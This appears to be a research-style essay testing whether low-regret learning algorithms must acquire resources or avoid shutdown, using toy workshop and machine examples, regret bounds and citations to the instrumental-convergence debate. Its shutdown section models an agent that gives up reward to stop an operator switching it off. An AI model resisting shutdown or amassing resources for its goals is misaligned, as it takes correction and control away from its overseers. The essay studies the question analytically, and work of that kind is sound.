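# Whether Low Regret Against Rich Policy Classes Implies Instrumental Power-Seeking

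## Regret, comparator classes and power-seeking

Regret measures how much more reward a decision-maker would have earned by following the best rule in some set of alternatives. It is a concept from online learning, the branch of machine learning that studies algorithms that must act while still learning how the world responds. An algorithm with low regret earns almost as much as the best rule in the set, and theorists commonly treat a proof of low regret as proof that the algorithm learns.

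In the literature on risks from artificial intelligence (AI), power-seeking means gathering resources, keeping options open or avoiding shutdown because these things help with some further goal. If the rules that earn the most in the set of alternatives seek power, an algorithm that earns almost as much would seem to have to seek power too. Whether this follows depends on how one counts regret and on how much more the power-seeking rules earn than the others.

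### Policies and environments

Theorists usually model an agent that acts repeatedly as moving through a Markov decision process (MDP). The version in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a starting state, a reward between 0 and 1 for each state, and a table of probabilities for the next state given the present state and the action. An agent in a given state therefore faces the same odds however it got there. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state or, more generally, after each history.

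An invented example shows the parts at work. An agent runs a carpentry workshop, and in every round it can either work or expand.

| State | Reward per round | Next state if it works | Next state if it expands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small workshop (start) | 0.5 | Small workshop | Building site |
| Building site | 0 | Large workshop | Large workshop |
| Large workshop | 1 | Large workshop | Large workshop |

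Every move here has a certain outcome. If one building permit in ten were not granted, the entry for the building site would be "large workshop with probability 0.9, small workshop with probability 0.1".

The horizon, T, is the number of rounds that count. A policy that never expands earns 0.5T. A policy that expands at once earns 0.5 in the first round, nothing in the second and 1 in every round after that, for a total of T − 1.5. Expanding is a mistake when T is 2 (0.5 against 1), ties when T is 3, and is far better when T is 100 (98.5 against 50). The expanding policy is a small example of an acquiring policy, which is one that gathers resources, keeps options open or avoids shutdown as a means to reward. The building site yields no reward, and the agent passes through it only to earn more later.

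Discounting, the other common way to weigh the future, multiplies a reward n rounds ahead by γⁿ instead of stopping at round T. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Kosoy also multiplies the whole sum by 1 − γ, which keeps the total between 0 and 1. The never-expanding policy is then worth 0.5 at any γ, and the expanding policy is worth 0.5(1 − γ) + γ². Expanding is worth 0.86 at γ = 0.9, so it is much better than never expanding, but only 0.46 at γ = 0.4, so it is worse. The two policies are equal at γ = 0.5. A discounted agent looks ahead roughly 1/(1 − γ) rounds, so raising γ towards 1 has much the same effect as lengthening the horizon.

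### What counts as low regret

Regret sets the agent, which theorists call the learner, against a comparator class: a set of policies that the theorist picks in advance. Over T rounds,

regret = (expected total reward of the best policy in the class) − (expected total reward of the learner),

where "expected" means the average over chance events in the environment and over any random choices the learner makes.

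The same behavior can have very different regret against different comparator classes. With T = 100, a learner that never expands the workshop has zero regret against a class containing only the never-expanding policy. If the class also contains the expanding policy, the learner's regret is 48.5 and grows by 0.5 for each further round. Regret can also be negative, because the learner may follow a policy that the class lacks. A learner that expands at once has a regret of −48.5 against the never-expanding policy alone.

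Comparator classes differ enormously in size. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) mostly use a small class, the policies that repeat a single action forever, so k actions give k comparators. They point out that bounds in reinforcement learning typically cover every mapping from states to actions. With two actions and twenty states, there are 2²⁰ such mappings, a little over a million. Kosoy compares the learner with an optimal policy for the environment, which amounts to including every policy in the class. "Rich" loosely describes classes towards this end of the range, which are large enough to include policies that accept a loss now for a gain much later.

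Regret is low when it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that regret per round tends to zero or below. Kosoy uses this condition to make precise the phrase "the agent learns the environment". Suppose a learner's regret after T rounds is at most 3√T. After 10,000 rounds, its regret is at most 300 units of reward, or 0.03 per round. After 1,000,000 rounds, it is at most 3,000 units, or 0.003 per round.

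The figure 3√T is realistic. EXP3 is a standard algorithm for the bandit problem, in which a learner picks one of k options each round and sees only that option's payoff. Arora and colleagues quote a regret bound of √(7Tk log k) for EXP3, which is about 3.1√T for two options, using the natural logarithm.

A bound of this kind covers a whole family of environments. In any single environment, a policy that happens to suit it has no regret, even if it learns nothing. A learner doesn't know at the outset which environment it faces, and it loses some reward while finding out. If the agent in the workshop spends twenty rounds in the small shop before it expands, it ends with T − 11 instead of T − 1.5. The loss of 9.5 units is permanent but doesn't grow with T, so this too is low regret.

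The workshop figures all use policy regret, which scores each comparator on what would have happened if the agent had followed it from the start. But most of the theory, including EXP3's bound, uses external regret, which scores each comparator on the situations that the learner's own past actions produced.

### Instrumental convergence

The argument that acquiring resources is useful for most goals is older than any theorem about it. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play if someone switches it off, so any action that lets this happen scores very low by the robot's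 own standard, and Omohundro concludes that it will resist. He argues similarly that having more space, time, free energy and matter helps with almost any goal.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. Some means are convergent in that "their attainment would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across many final goals and situations. Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them, and his examples include survival and resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. People file tax returns because doing so avoids trouble with nearly everything else they want, not because they have a drive to file. A policy can likewise acquire resources without any such urge. Instrumental convergence describes what the policy does and why that serves the agent's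 goal.

Bostrom also qualified the thesis in ways that matter when we add up rewards. An agent without cheap technology for gathering or using resources may use up more than it gains by acquiring them. An agent that starts late may find that its rivals have already taken everything within reach. He also lists a very high discount rate, which is a low γ in the notation above, among the reasons that even an unrivalled superintelligence might choose not to develop some technology. For example, the workshop agent with γ = 0.4 could make a profitable expansion but does better not to.

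### The argument in steps

With these terms in place, the worry becomes an argument with three premises.

1. The comparator class contains an acquiring policy.
2. That policy earns more than any policy that does not acquire.
3. The learner has low regret against the class.

The first conclusion is that the learner matches the acquiring policy's reward, up to a per-round shortfall that shrinks towards zero. The second conclusion is that the learner itself acquires.

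As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published this whole argument. The version above is a reconstruction that takes its regret premise from online learning and its premise about what earns reward from the debate over instrumental convergence. Writers in that debate generally start from agents that have goals and pursue them well. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes an agent that maximises expected utility, and remarks that the field still lacked a satisfactory general formal argument that power is a convergent goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the best reward attainable from a state, averaged over many reward functions. They prove theorems about optimal policies and leave learned policies to future work. A regret version of the argument would be interesting because low regret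 is a weaker assumption than either paper's. It doesn't require the learner to have goals or be exactly optimal, only that its total reward stay close to that of the best policy in the comparator class.

The learner earns at least what the best policy in the class earns, minus the learner's regret. The best policy earns at least as much as the acquiring policy, which is also in the class. The learner therefore earns at least as much as the acquiring policy, minus that regret. This argument uses premises 1 and 3, and it would hold even if acquiring were a poor strategy.

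Matching a policy's reward does not show that the learner acquires resources, because reward does not determine behavior. Two workshops can earn the same income when one has built a larger shop and the other has found better customers. Premise 2 is meant to rule out cases like the second workshop, so it has to cover every policy the learner could follow, including those outside the comparator class.

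Even if premise 2 is true, it may not be enough, because the acquiring policy might earn only slightly more. Suppose it earns 0.501 per round and the best policy that does not acquire earns 0.5. Over a million rounds, the gap between them is 1,000 units. A learner with a regret bound of 3√T may lose up to 3,000 units, so it can go the entire run without acquiring and still stay within its bound.

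Philosophers have found a similar gap in the informal thesis. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits Bostrom's formulation into the claim that certain means would help with many goals and the claim that many agents would pursue those means, and he denies that the first implies the second. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he were sure of getting away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly argues that substantial further assumptions are needed to get from the usefulness of self-preservation to a serious difficulty in shutting systems down.

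The bank example is a weaker objection to the regret argument than to Bostrom's. If a learner's scruples lose it a steady amount of reward in every round, its regret grows in proportion to T, which premise 3 rules out. Scruples survive if the reward function already compensates for them, or if they reduce reward by less than the bound allows. Thorstad's other objection, that pursuing some power is far from pursuing enough to disempower humanity, still applies in full. The second conclusion doesn't specify how much power the agent pursues, so even an agent that moves to a larger workshop satisfies it.

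The designer can also choose to make Premise 1 false. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) prove that their agent has sublinear regret against its best mentor and also satisfies a safety property. If no mentor seeks power, low regret against the mentors does not determine how the agent compares with power-seeking policies.

The closest published work to the whole argument is Nayebi (2026), *What Capable Agents Must Know*, which also reasons from low regret to something the agent must have. It shows that low average regret on suitable prediction tasks forces an agent to have certain internal structure, namely memory and something like a model of its world. The proofs rest on an identity about a choice between two actions with different chances of success. Regret, as a fraction of the best attainable success rate, equals the probability of taking the worse action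 multiplied by the relative gap between the two success rates. If the actions succeed 90% and 60% of the time, the relative gap is one third, and an agent with 5% regret takes the worse action exactly 15% of the time. If they succeed 61% and 60% of the time, an agent that always takes the worse action has less than 2% regret, so a 5% regret bound does not restrict which action it takes.

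## How low regret can force a learner to acquire resources

Nayebi's arithmetic for a choice between two actions extends to whole policies if the agent's work divides into separate episodes. Each episode lasts H steps, and then the environment returns to its starting state, which undoes anything the agent has built, spent or broken. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) studies learners in this setting. The learner picks a policy at the start of each episode, and its regret adds up over all K episodes.

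Each whole-episode policy can then be treated as one option in a bandit problem. A policy that spends two steps building a machine and profits from it in the third is a single option, so its payoff includes both the cost and the profit. Arora and colleagues show that external regret and policy regret are equal whenever a learner's earlier choices don't affect its later losses, which is the case here because nothing carries over between episodes.

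Resets also let a learner recover from mistakes. Liaw and Plaut (2026) point out in *Learning When Not to Learn* that nearly all theory of sequential decisions assumes a learner can recover from any error. For MDPs, this usually means either that the environment resets after every episode or that the agent can reach any state from any other. A learner that never resets and can make irreversible mistakes may be unable to attain low regret.

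### The bound and its proof

A policy's shortfall is the amount by which its expected reward per episode falls below the best policy's. Every episode in which the learner follows a policy adds that policy's shortfall to the regret. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, accordingly write regret as a weighted count:

regret = sum over all policies of (shortfall × expected number of episodes in which the learner follows that policy).

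If a learner follows the best policy for 90 episodes, a policy with a shortfall of 2 per episode for 7 episodes, and a policy with a shortfall of 6 per episode for 3 episodes, its regret is 0 + 14 + 18 = 32.

Now suppose that every policy that does not acquire has a shortfall of at least Δ, where Δ is positive. An episode in which the learner acquires adds zero or more to the regret, because no policy beats the best one. An episode in which it does not acquire adds at least Δ. Therefore

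regret ≥ Δ × (expected number of episodes without acquisition),

and dividing both sides by Δ gives

expected number of episodes without acquisition ≤ regret / Δ.

The proof works for any learning algorithm. If regret is low, the share of episodes without acquisition tends to zero as K grows, however small Δ is. But for a given K, the bound restricts the learner only if Δ exceeds the regret per episode.

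Regret and the gap must be measured in the same units. If a designer multiplies every reward by ten, the best policy stays the same, but a policy with a regret of 1 now has a regret of 10, as *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) observes. The gap also grows tenfold, so their ratio doesn't change. But we can't infer anything about behavior from a regret of, say, 300 unless we also know the gap.

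### A second machine

Suppose an agent has one machine and an episode of ten steps. If it works from the start, it earns 1 per step, or 10 in total. If it spends the first two steps building a second machine, it earns nothing during those steps and 2 per step for the remaining eight, or 16 in total. No policy without the second machine earns more than 10, so Δ is 6. Over 10,000 episodes, a learner with regret of at most 300 therefore fails to build the second machine in at most 300 / 6 = 50 episodes on average, or 0.5% of them.

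As in the carpentry workshop, the outcome depends on the horizon, here the episode length H. Working at once earns H and building first earns 2(H − 2), so the two policies tie at four steps. The table shows what a regret of at most 300 over 10,000 episodes implies for several episode lengths.

| Steps per episode | Work at once | Build first | Limit on the learner's behavior, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
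| 3 | 3 | 2 | Builds in at most 300 episodes |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | None |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | Does not build in at most 300 episodes |
| 10 | 10 | 16 | Does not build in at most 50 episodes |
| 16 | 16 | 28 | Does not build in at most 25 episodes |

With three steps, building leaves only one productive step, so building is the mistake. Low regret then forces the learner not to acquire resources, by the same proof with the two groups of policies exchanged.

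The proof also needs the comparator class to contain an optimal policy. Suppose that the best policy in the class works for two steps, builds for two and then earns 2 per step for six, for a total of 14. A learner that builds at once earns 16, which is 2 more than this comparator. Two such episodes offset one in which the learner never builds, earns 10 and falls 4 behind. The learner can therefore have zero regret while going without the second machine in a third of its episodes. If the class is rich enough to include building at once, a learner that skips the second machine this often no longer has low regret.

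Low regret can limit acquisition as well as force it. Suppose the agent can build any number of extra machines, each taking two steps, and earns 1 per machine for each step it spends working rather than building. Over ten steps with m extra machines, it earns (10 − 2m)(1 + m), which is 10, 16, 18, 16 and 10 for zero to four extra machines. Two is best, and any other number earns at least 2 less per episode. A learner with regret of at most 300 therefore builds a number other than two in at most 150 episodes on average. The best number rises with the length of the episode, reaching twelve at fifty steps.

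### Learners that attain low regret

These examples assumed a regret of 300, but standard algorithms do attain low regret when episodes reset. The upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm picks the option with the highest sum of average payoff so far and a bonus, which is larger for options it has tried less often. For payoffs between 0 and 1, two options and one common setting of the bonus, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's bound on its regret is 6 ln K / Δ + 3.

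We can apply this bound to the ten-step episode with at most one extra machine by dividing all rewards by 16, which reduces the gap from 6 to 0.375. If the learner chooses only between working at once and building first, the bound allows about 400 episodes without building out of 10,000 (4%), or about 600 out of 1,000,000 (0.06%). These figures hold even if chance events make the payoffs noisy. In the example as stated, the outcome of every move is certain, so a learner that knows this can try each policy once and keep the better one, for a total regret of 6 in the original units.

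Thompson sampling, another standard algorithm, draws a random plausible value for each option in every round and picks the option with the highest draw. Han (2026), in *Thompson sampling*, calculates that its usual Gaussian version picks an inferior option about 2(σ/Δ)² ln K times over K episodes when K is large, where σ is the standard deviation of the payoff noise. If σ equals the gap Δ, this is about 18 episodes out of 10,000.

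Low regret is harder to attain when acquiring resources takes a long chain of correct steps. In lectures on statistical reinforcement learning, Jamieson uses the example of a combination lock, where the agent gets a reward only if it chooses the right action at every step. With two actions per step, an agent that acts at random succeeds on average once in 1,024 episodes if the lock has ten steps, and about once in a million if it has twenty. A learner that explores this way may fail to acquire resources because it never discovers that doing so increases its reward. Its regret is then high, so it is not a counterexample to the bound.

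Dann and colleagues' algorithm, UBEV, explores more efficiently. It plans with optimistic estimates for actions it has tried only a few times, which leads it to test unfamiliar parts of the environment systematically. It also learns the effects of individual actions, so it doesn't have to try every whole-episode policy separately. Apart from logarithmic factors, its regret bound grows with √K and the square of the episode's length, rather than exponentially with length.

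### Averages, rare runs and exploration

The limit of 50 episodes in the machine example is an average over possible runs. A learner would meet it exactly if it built the second machine in every episode of 99.5% of runs and never built it in the other 0.5%. The average still limits how common bad runs can be. At most one run in ten can have 500 or more episodes in which the learner leaves out the second machine.

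Such rare failures occur with real algorithms. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that UCB's regret usually stays close to its expected value but has a small chance of growing in proportion to K. This chance shrinks only as a power of K, whereas algorithms that know the number of rounds in advance can make it shrink exponentially.

Low regret also does not require the learner to settle on one policy for good. Dann and colleagues show that an algorithm with low expected regret in every two-option bandit with random payoffs of 0 or 1 must keep picking both options forever, though it picks the worse one ever more rarely. If it stopped trying the option that looked worse, it might miss that this option was better, and its regret would then grow in proportion to K. A low-regret learner therefore still occasionally forgoes acquiring resources where acquisition is the better option, and occasionally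 acquires them where it is not.

Someone who worries about acquisition may care more about these occasional attempts than about the average. Dann and colleagues raise a similar problem in medical treatment, where the same regret bound can allow either a few severe complications or many minor side effects. They propose a stricter standard, Uniform-PAC (probably approximately correct). With high probability, a learner that meets it falls short of the best policy by more than ε in only a limited number of episodes, for every positive ε at once. If we choose an ε below Δ, every episode without acquisition counts towards that number. UBEV meets this standard, so when acquisition is optimal, with high probability it acquires resources in every episode after some point. The tradeoff is a small chance that it will be permanently wrong.

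### Avoiding shutdown

The same bound applies to resisting shutdown. Suppose the agent has one machine, cannot build another and earns 1 per step. With probability 0.1, an operator switches it off after step 5, and it earns nothing for the rest of the episode. The agent can prevent this by giving up one step of work early on.

In a ten-step episode, an agent that prevents shutdown earns 9. An agent that allows shutdown earns 10 with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1, for an average of 9.5. Preventing shutdown therefore loses 0.5 per episode on average. If the learner's regret is at most 300 over 10,000 episodes, it prevents shutdown in at most 600 of them on average.

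In a twenty-step episode, preventing shutdown earns 19, while leaving it possible earns an expected 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 5 = 18.5. Low regret now favours prevention, but only weakly, because the gap is just 0.5 per episode. The learner can still leave shutdown possible in up to 600 of 10,000 episodes, or 6%. If its regret bound is 3√K over K episodes, this limit falls to 1% at 360,000 episodes.

Preventing shutdown increases expected reward when the chance of shutdown multiplied by the number of steps at stake exceeds the reward given up to prevent it. At a 10% chance, this happens beyond 15 steps, and at a 1% chance, beyond 105 steps. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) finds a similar pattern in bandits where an agent's budget can run out. With a small budget and a short horizon, the best policy takes risks because the agent has little future reward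 to lose. With a long horizon, the agent has to choose safe actions that give less reward.

Avoiding shutdown and gathering resources need not go together. Suppose the agent can also build the second machine. In a ten-step episode, it earns 15 on average if it builds the machine and leaves shutdown possible, and 14 if it builds the machine and prevents shutdown. The best policy therefore builds the machine and leaves shutdown possible. In a twenty-step episode, these averages are 33 and 34, so the best policy builds the machine and prevents shutdown. Because the second machine increases the reward lost with each missed step, the gap for prevention is now 1 rather than 0.5, which halves the number of episodes in which the learner can leave shutdown possible.

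This matters for a step that Thorstad questions in Turner and colleagues' paper. They conjecture that agents that care enough about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, and Thorstad remarks that they give no extended argument for moving from shutdown avoidance to that conclusion. The regret argument requires a separate gap for each behavior. It also matters how the agent carries out prevention, which in the example takes one step of work and harms nobody. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* notes that an argument that self-preservation leads to catastrophe must also address situations in which the agent's actions would cause one.

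### When another route pays as well

The bound disappears if some policy earns as much as the acquiring policy without acquiring resources. In the ten-step machine example, suppose the agent can instead spend two steps repairing its original machine, which then earns 2 per step. The total is again 16, but the agent has acquired nothing. A learner that builds in every episode and a learner that repairs in every episode both have zero regret.

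What the learner does then depends on its algorithm. Kalvit and Zeevi (2021) prove in *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms* that UCB eventually divides its choices about evenly between two equally good options. Thompson sampling may not. In a version for rewards of 0 or 1, every split is equally likely if both options always give 1. Over 10,000 episodes, the learner is as likely to build in 12 as in 5,000. Early choices reinforce themselves. If the learner happens to build in the first episode, the success raises its estimate for building, while its estimate for repairing stays the same, so it builds in the second episode with probability 2/3.

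Han shows that under Gaussian Thompson sampling, this unpredictability persists however long the learner runs when several options tie for best. An option's share of rounds settles at a predictable value only if the option is inferior or is the only best one.

Low regret also constrains a learner little when two options are nearly tied. For payoffs between 0 and 1, Kalvit and Zeevi show that UCB still divides its choices about evenly if the gap is much smaller than √(ln K / K), which is about 0.03 for K = 10,000 episodes. If the gap is exactly this size, their formula implies that the standard version of UCB chooses the better option about 72% of the time in the long run. In the machine example, the gap is this size when the repair policy earns about 15.5 instead of 16, and the learner would then repair in roughly 28% of episodes.

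The gap therefore depends on the best policy that does not acquire resources, however unusual that policy is. If a single such policy earns 15.9, the gap falls from 6 to 0.1, and a regret of 300 allows up to 3,000 episodes without acquisition instead of 50. The power-seeking theorems address how often environments offer such policies.

### Behavior and motive

Even where the bound holds, it restricts only what the learner does. A UCB learner stores an average payoff and a count for each option. If it builds the second machine in 99.5% of episodes, it does so because the option labelled "build first" has the higher average. The algorithm doesn't represent machines or have a preference for owning one.

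A learner that valued machines for their own sake and one that valued them only as a means to reward would both build in ten-step episodes, but three-step episodes can distinguish them. A learner that kept building in three-step episodes would lose 1 unit of reward each time, and its regret would grow in proportion to K. Low regret at both lengths therefore requires the learner to build only where building increases its total reward, apart from occasional exploration. An agent that treated machines purely as a means to reward would behave this way, but so would a simple program that kept one table of averages for each episode length, without any reasoning about means and ends.

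The difference matters when the learner faces a situation that its regret bound does not cover. Suppose a new option gives the agent control of a neighboring workshop. A UCB learner would try this option once because it has no data on it, just as it would try a new option to sweep the floor. An agent that understood resources as a general means to reward might take over the workshop at once and leave the floor alone. Both agents could have had the same regret up to that point.

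## Whether the comparison credits a policy for changing the future

The bound in the machine examples relied on resets, which make external regret and policy regret equal for whole-episode policies. But resources matter mostly because they last. For an agent that is never reset, the two kinds of regret can differ enormously, because external regret gives a policy no credit for improving the agent's later circumstances.

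### The two formulas

Arora and colleagues define both measures in terms of losses, but they are easier to follow here as rewards. Let rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) be the reward in round t when the agent has taken the actions a₁ to aₜ. The reward can depend on the whole sequence, as it must if actions have lasting effects. The learner takes the actions x₁, x₂, … and a comparator would have taken y₁, y₂, …. For the comparator that makes the result largest,

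external regret = expected sum over t of [rₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, yₜ) − rₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, xₜ)],

policy regret = sum over t of rₜ(y₁, …, yₜ) − expected sum over t of rₜ(x₁, …, xₜ).

Both measures use the same reward for the learner but score the comparator differently. External regret scores the comparator's action in each round against the history that the learner's actions produced, so the comparator's earlier actions never affect its later rewards, for better or worse. Arora and colleagues point out that no agent could be in this position, because the environment would have to react to the learner's original actions while the learner secretly took different ones. They see no clear reason to use such a case as a baseline.

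The formulas agree when the environment doesn't react to the agent, as with a bet on tomorrow's weather. Theorists call such an environment oblivious.

### One life of 1,000 steps

Suppose the agent with one machine has a single life of 1,000 steps and can spend two of them building a second machine. A learner that never builds earns 1,000. The policy "build for two steps, then work" would have earned 2 × 998 = 1,996, so the learner's policy regret is 996.

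To compute external regret, we score the same policy one step at a time on the learner's history. In each of the first two steps, the policy builds and earns nothing, while the learner earns 1. From the third step on, the policy works, but the learner's history still has only one machine, so the policy earns 1 per step, as the learner does. Its total is 998, so the learner's external regret is −2. The table adds the reverse case, in which the learner builds and the comparator doesn't.

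| Learner | Comparator | Learner's reward | Comparator's score (external) | Comparator's score (policy) | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never builds | Builds, then works | 1,000 | 998 | 1,996 | −2 | 996 |
| Builds, then works | Never builds | 1,996 | 1,998 | 1,000 | 2 | −996 |

In the second row, the comparator works with a machine that it never built, so the learner that earns almost twice as much has slightly worse external regret. External regret and policy regret differ even more over a longer life. Over a million steps, the learner that never builds still has an external regret of −2 against the building policy, but its policy regret is 999,996.

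A richer comparator class doesn't solve this problem. In the history of a learner that never builds, working earns 1 and building earns 0 at every step, so no sequence of actions can score more than 1,000. Even if the class contained all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences of working and building, the learner's external regret would still be zero.

Arora and colleagues point out that a learner can lower its external regret either by earning more or by reducing what its comparators score. They imagine an algorithm that finds an action which always brings the worst possible loss in the next round, whatever the learner then does. If the algorithm repeats this action forever, its external regret stops growing, because every comparator loses as much as it does. They write that such an algorithm is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". In the machine example, an agent that wrecked its workshop in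 the first step, so that neither working nor building ever yielded any reward again, would have an external regret of 1 and a policy regret of 1,996.

### A first action that decides everything

Policy regret measures what the argument needs, but it cannot replace external regret in every theorem without restrictions on the environment. Arora and colleagues prove that for any learner, there is an environment in which its policy regret grows in proportion to T, even against comparators that repeat one action.

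The learner has no feedback before the first round, so its algorithm alone determines the probability of each first action. Pick an action y that the learner takes first with probability p > 0. Let the loss be 0 in the first round and, in every later round, 1 if the first action was y and 0 otherwise. The learner's expected loss over T rounds is p(T − 1). A policy that always repeats an action other than y has zero loss, so expected policy regret is at least p(T − 1). With two actions, one has a first-round probability of at least 1/2, and choosing it as y gives an expected policy regret of at least 499.5 over 1,000 rounds. External regret is zero because, given the learner's history, all actions have the same loss in each round.

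The environment in this proof depends on the learner. Another learner, with different odds for its first action, might do well there, and an agent that knew the rules would. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers all environments. Resets don't make such a guarantee possible if the agent faces an opponent that remembers earlier episodes. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) extends the construction to this case by letting the opponent's behaviour in every episode depend on the policy the learner chose in the first. External regret is again zero, and the learner could have done better only by choosing a different policy in the first episode.

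Arora and colleagues also describe an environment in which EXP3, the bandit algorithm from the first section, fails even though no single choice does lasting damage. In each round, the environment sets each option's loss equal to the probability that EXP3 would choose it. EXP3 ends up choosing evenly, so with two options it keeps losing about 0.5 per round. If an agent always chose the same option, its loss would fall towards zero, because EXP3, given the same losses, would choose that option less and less often.

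### Environments with a short memory

Low policy regret becomes attainable if actions stop affecting rewards after a fixed number of rounds. An environment has memory m if the reward in each round depends only on the current action and the m actions before it. An oblivious environment has memory 0, and adding a fee for switching between options gives it memory 1.

Suppose the agent has a second machine that runs only if the agent serviced it in the previous round. The agent earns 0.5 in a round of uninterrupted work and 0.3 in a round that includes servicing, because servicing takes time. When the second machine runs, it adds 0.4 to either kind of round. The agent therefore earns 0.7 per round if it always services the machine and 0.5 if it never does.

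Keeping external regret low leads the learner to the worse policy. Servicing earns 0.2 less in the current round, whatever happened in the previous one, so each round with servicing adds 0.2 to the external regret against "never service". EXP3's regret bound for two options is about 3,100 over a million rounds, so the learner services the machine in at most about 15,600 of them on average, or 1.6%. This is the same counting argument as for whole episodes, but here low regret forces the learner to give up a profitable resource.

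Arora and colleagues' remedy is to divide the T rounds into batches of τ rounds. The algorithm chooses one option per batch, repeats it throughout, and then receives only the batch's average result. With batches of 47 rounds, a servicing batch averages at least 0.69, because only its first round can lack the second machine. A batch without servicing averages at most 0.51. The algorithm is still EXP3, but the averages it learns from now include nearly all of what servicing brings in.

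The proof follows the same idea. After the first m rounds of a batch, the environment's memory contains only the option that the learner is currently repeating, so the reward is the same as if the learner had always repeated it. At most m rounds per batch give a comparator the wrong score, each by at most 1. If R(J) bounds the original algorithm's external regret over J rounds, and batches are longer than m, then

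policy regret ≤ τ × R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

The first term is the original algorithm's regret when each batch counts as one round, multiplied by the batch length. The second covers the rounds with wrong scores, and the third covers any rounds left over at the end. Longer batches shrink the second term but leave the algorithm fewer choices to learn from. For EXP3, a batch length proportional to T^(1/3) gives a policy regret of about (m + 1)(7k log k)^(1/3) T^(2/3), where k is the number of options.

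In the servicing example this comes to about 42,700 over a million rounds. Each round without servicing now adds 0.2 to the learner's policy regret, so on average the learner can skip servicing in at most 21% of rounds. Over a billion rounds the limit is about 2%. These limits are much looser than the 1.6% that external regret gave for a million rounds, but they push the learner towards the policy that earns more.

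Arora and colleagues did not know whether a better method could beat T^(2/3). Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013), in *Bandits with Switching Costs*, proved that none can, apart from logarithmic factors, when the learner sees only the reward of the option it chose. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013) proves that if the environment has a memory, regret of order T^(2/3) is unavoidable even when the learner sees the reward every option would have given in the current round, because those rewards still depend on the learner's own history. In the servicing example, the learner would see every round that servicing gives 0.2 less reward. The rate returns to √T if the learner also sees the reward it would have received after every other recent sequence of actions, which Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2014), in *Online Learning with Composite Loss Functions*, call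 counterfactual feedback. An agent could work out these rewards for itself if it had an accurate model of its environment, but not if it only recorded the rewards it saw.

### Resources that last

A machine that never wears out doesn't fit this theorem. If the agent builds it in the first two steps, the reward in step 1,000 still depends on those steps, so the memory is as long as the agent's life. This is true even though the next state of an MDP depends only on the present state and action, because the state includes the fact that the agent has two machines, which carries the effect of the first two actions forward indefinitely.

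Even when resources have a limited life, these bounds are useful only over long runs. When the designer doesn't know m and sets the batch length from T alone, the bound for two options is about 2.1(m + 1)T^(2/3). Since no learner can lose more than 1 per round, the bound is informative only once it falls below T, which takes about 10(m + 1)³ rounds, or ten million for a machine that lasts 100 rounds. A designer who knows m can choose the batch length that minimises the formula above, which lowers the bound to roughly 4m^(1/3)T^(2/3). That bound becomes informative at around 65m rounds, or 6,500 for the same machine. Guaranteeing policy regret of at most 0.1 per round still takes about 65,000m rounds, or 6.5 million. In practice, the resource has to wear out and be replaced many thousands of times, which gives the learner the repeated attempts that resets would otherwise provide.

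EXP3's bound covers only policies that repeat one option forever, so it excludes "build for two steps, then work". Arora and colleagues extend the theorem to sequences that switch options up to a fixed number of times, which includes this policy. With memory m, however, a machine built at the start increases reward for at most m rounds, and the bound soon exceeds that gain. A policy that keeps replacing its machine would gain more reward in every cycle, but its number of switches grows with T and eventually passes any fixed limit. To include this policy, the designer would have to offer the whole cycle, such as "build for two steps, then work for ten", as a single option.

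### When the environment contains other agents

In the servicing example, low external regret works against the better policy. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) prove in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that low external regret and low policy regret can even be fully incompatible. Their environment has two actions, which we can think of as resting a fishing ground and fishing it. If the agent rested the ground in each of the previous two rounds, fishing gives a reward of 1 and resting again gives 1/2 (perhaps from visitors). Otherwise, both actions give 0.

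Always resting earns 1/2 per round, and in the long run no policy earns more. But when an agent always rests, the ground is ready to fish every round, so external regret credits "always fish" with 1 per round and grows by 1/2 each round. A learner with low external regret must therefore rarely rest when the ground is ready. The best it can do is rest twice, fish, and repeat, which earns 1/3 per round and gives a policy regret of T/6. According to the paper's proof, such a learner earns almost nothing. That is too strong, since this cycle has zero external regret, but the theorem still holds because a learner can't keep both external regret and policy regret low.

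Here, external regret doesn't count what a policy uses up against it, which is the opposite of the error in the machine example, where external regret gave a policy no credit for what it builds. Low external regret can therefore lead a learner to take resources when doing so isn't worthwhile, as well as to neglect resources that are worth taking.

Arora, Dinitz and colleagues argue that such environments are less likely when the other side is also trying to earn reward. Suppose two players each run an algorithm with low external regret, and both algorithms are stable, meaning that a change in the opponent's last m actions barely alters what they do next. Then both players also have low policy regret against comparators that deviate over the last m rounds. EXP3 is stable. The result holds because a stable opponent hardly reacts to a short deviation, so the learner's history and the comparator's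 are nearly the same. It offers little support for an argument about acquisition, where the interesting policies greatly change the agent's circumstances, as in a workshop with a second machine, where the environment responds fully after two steps.

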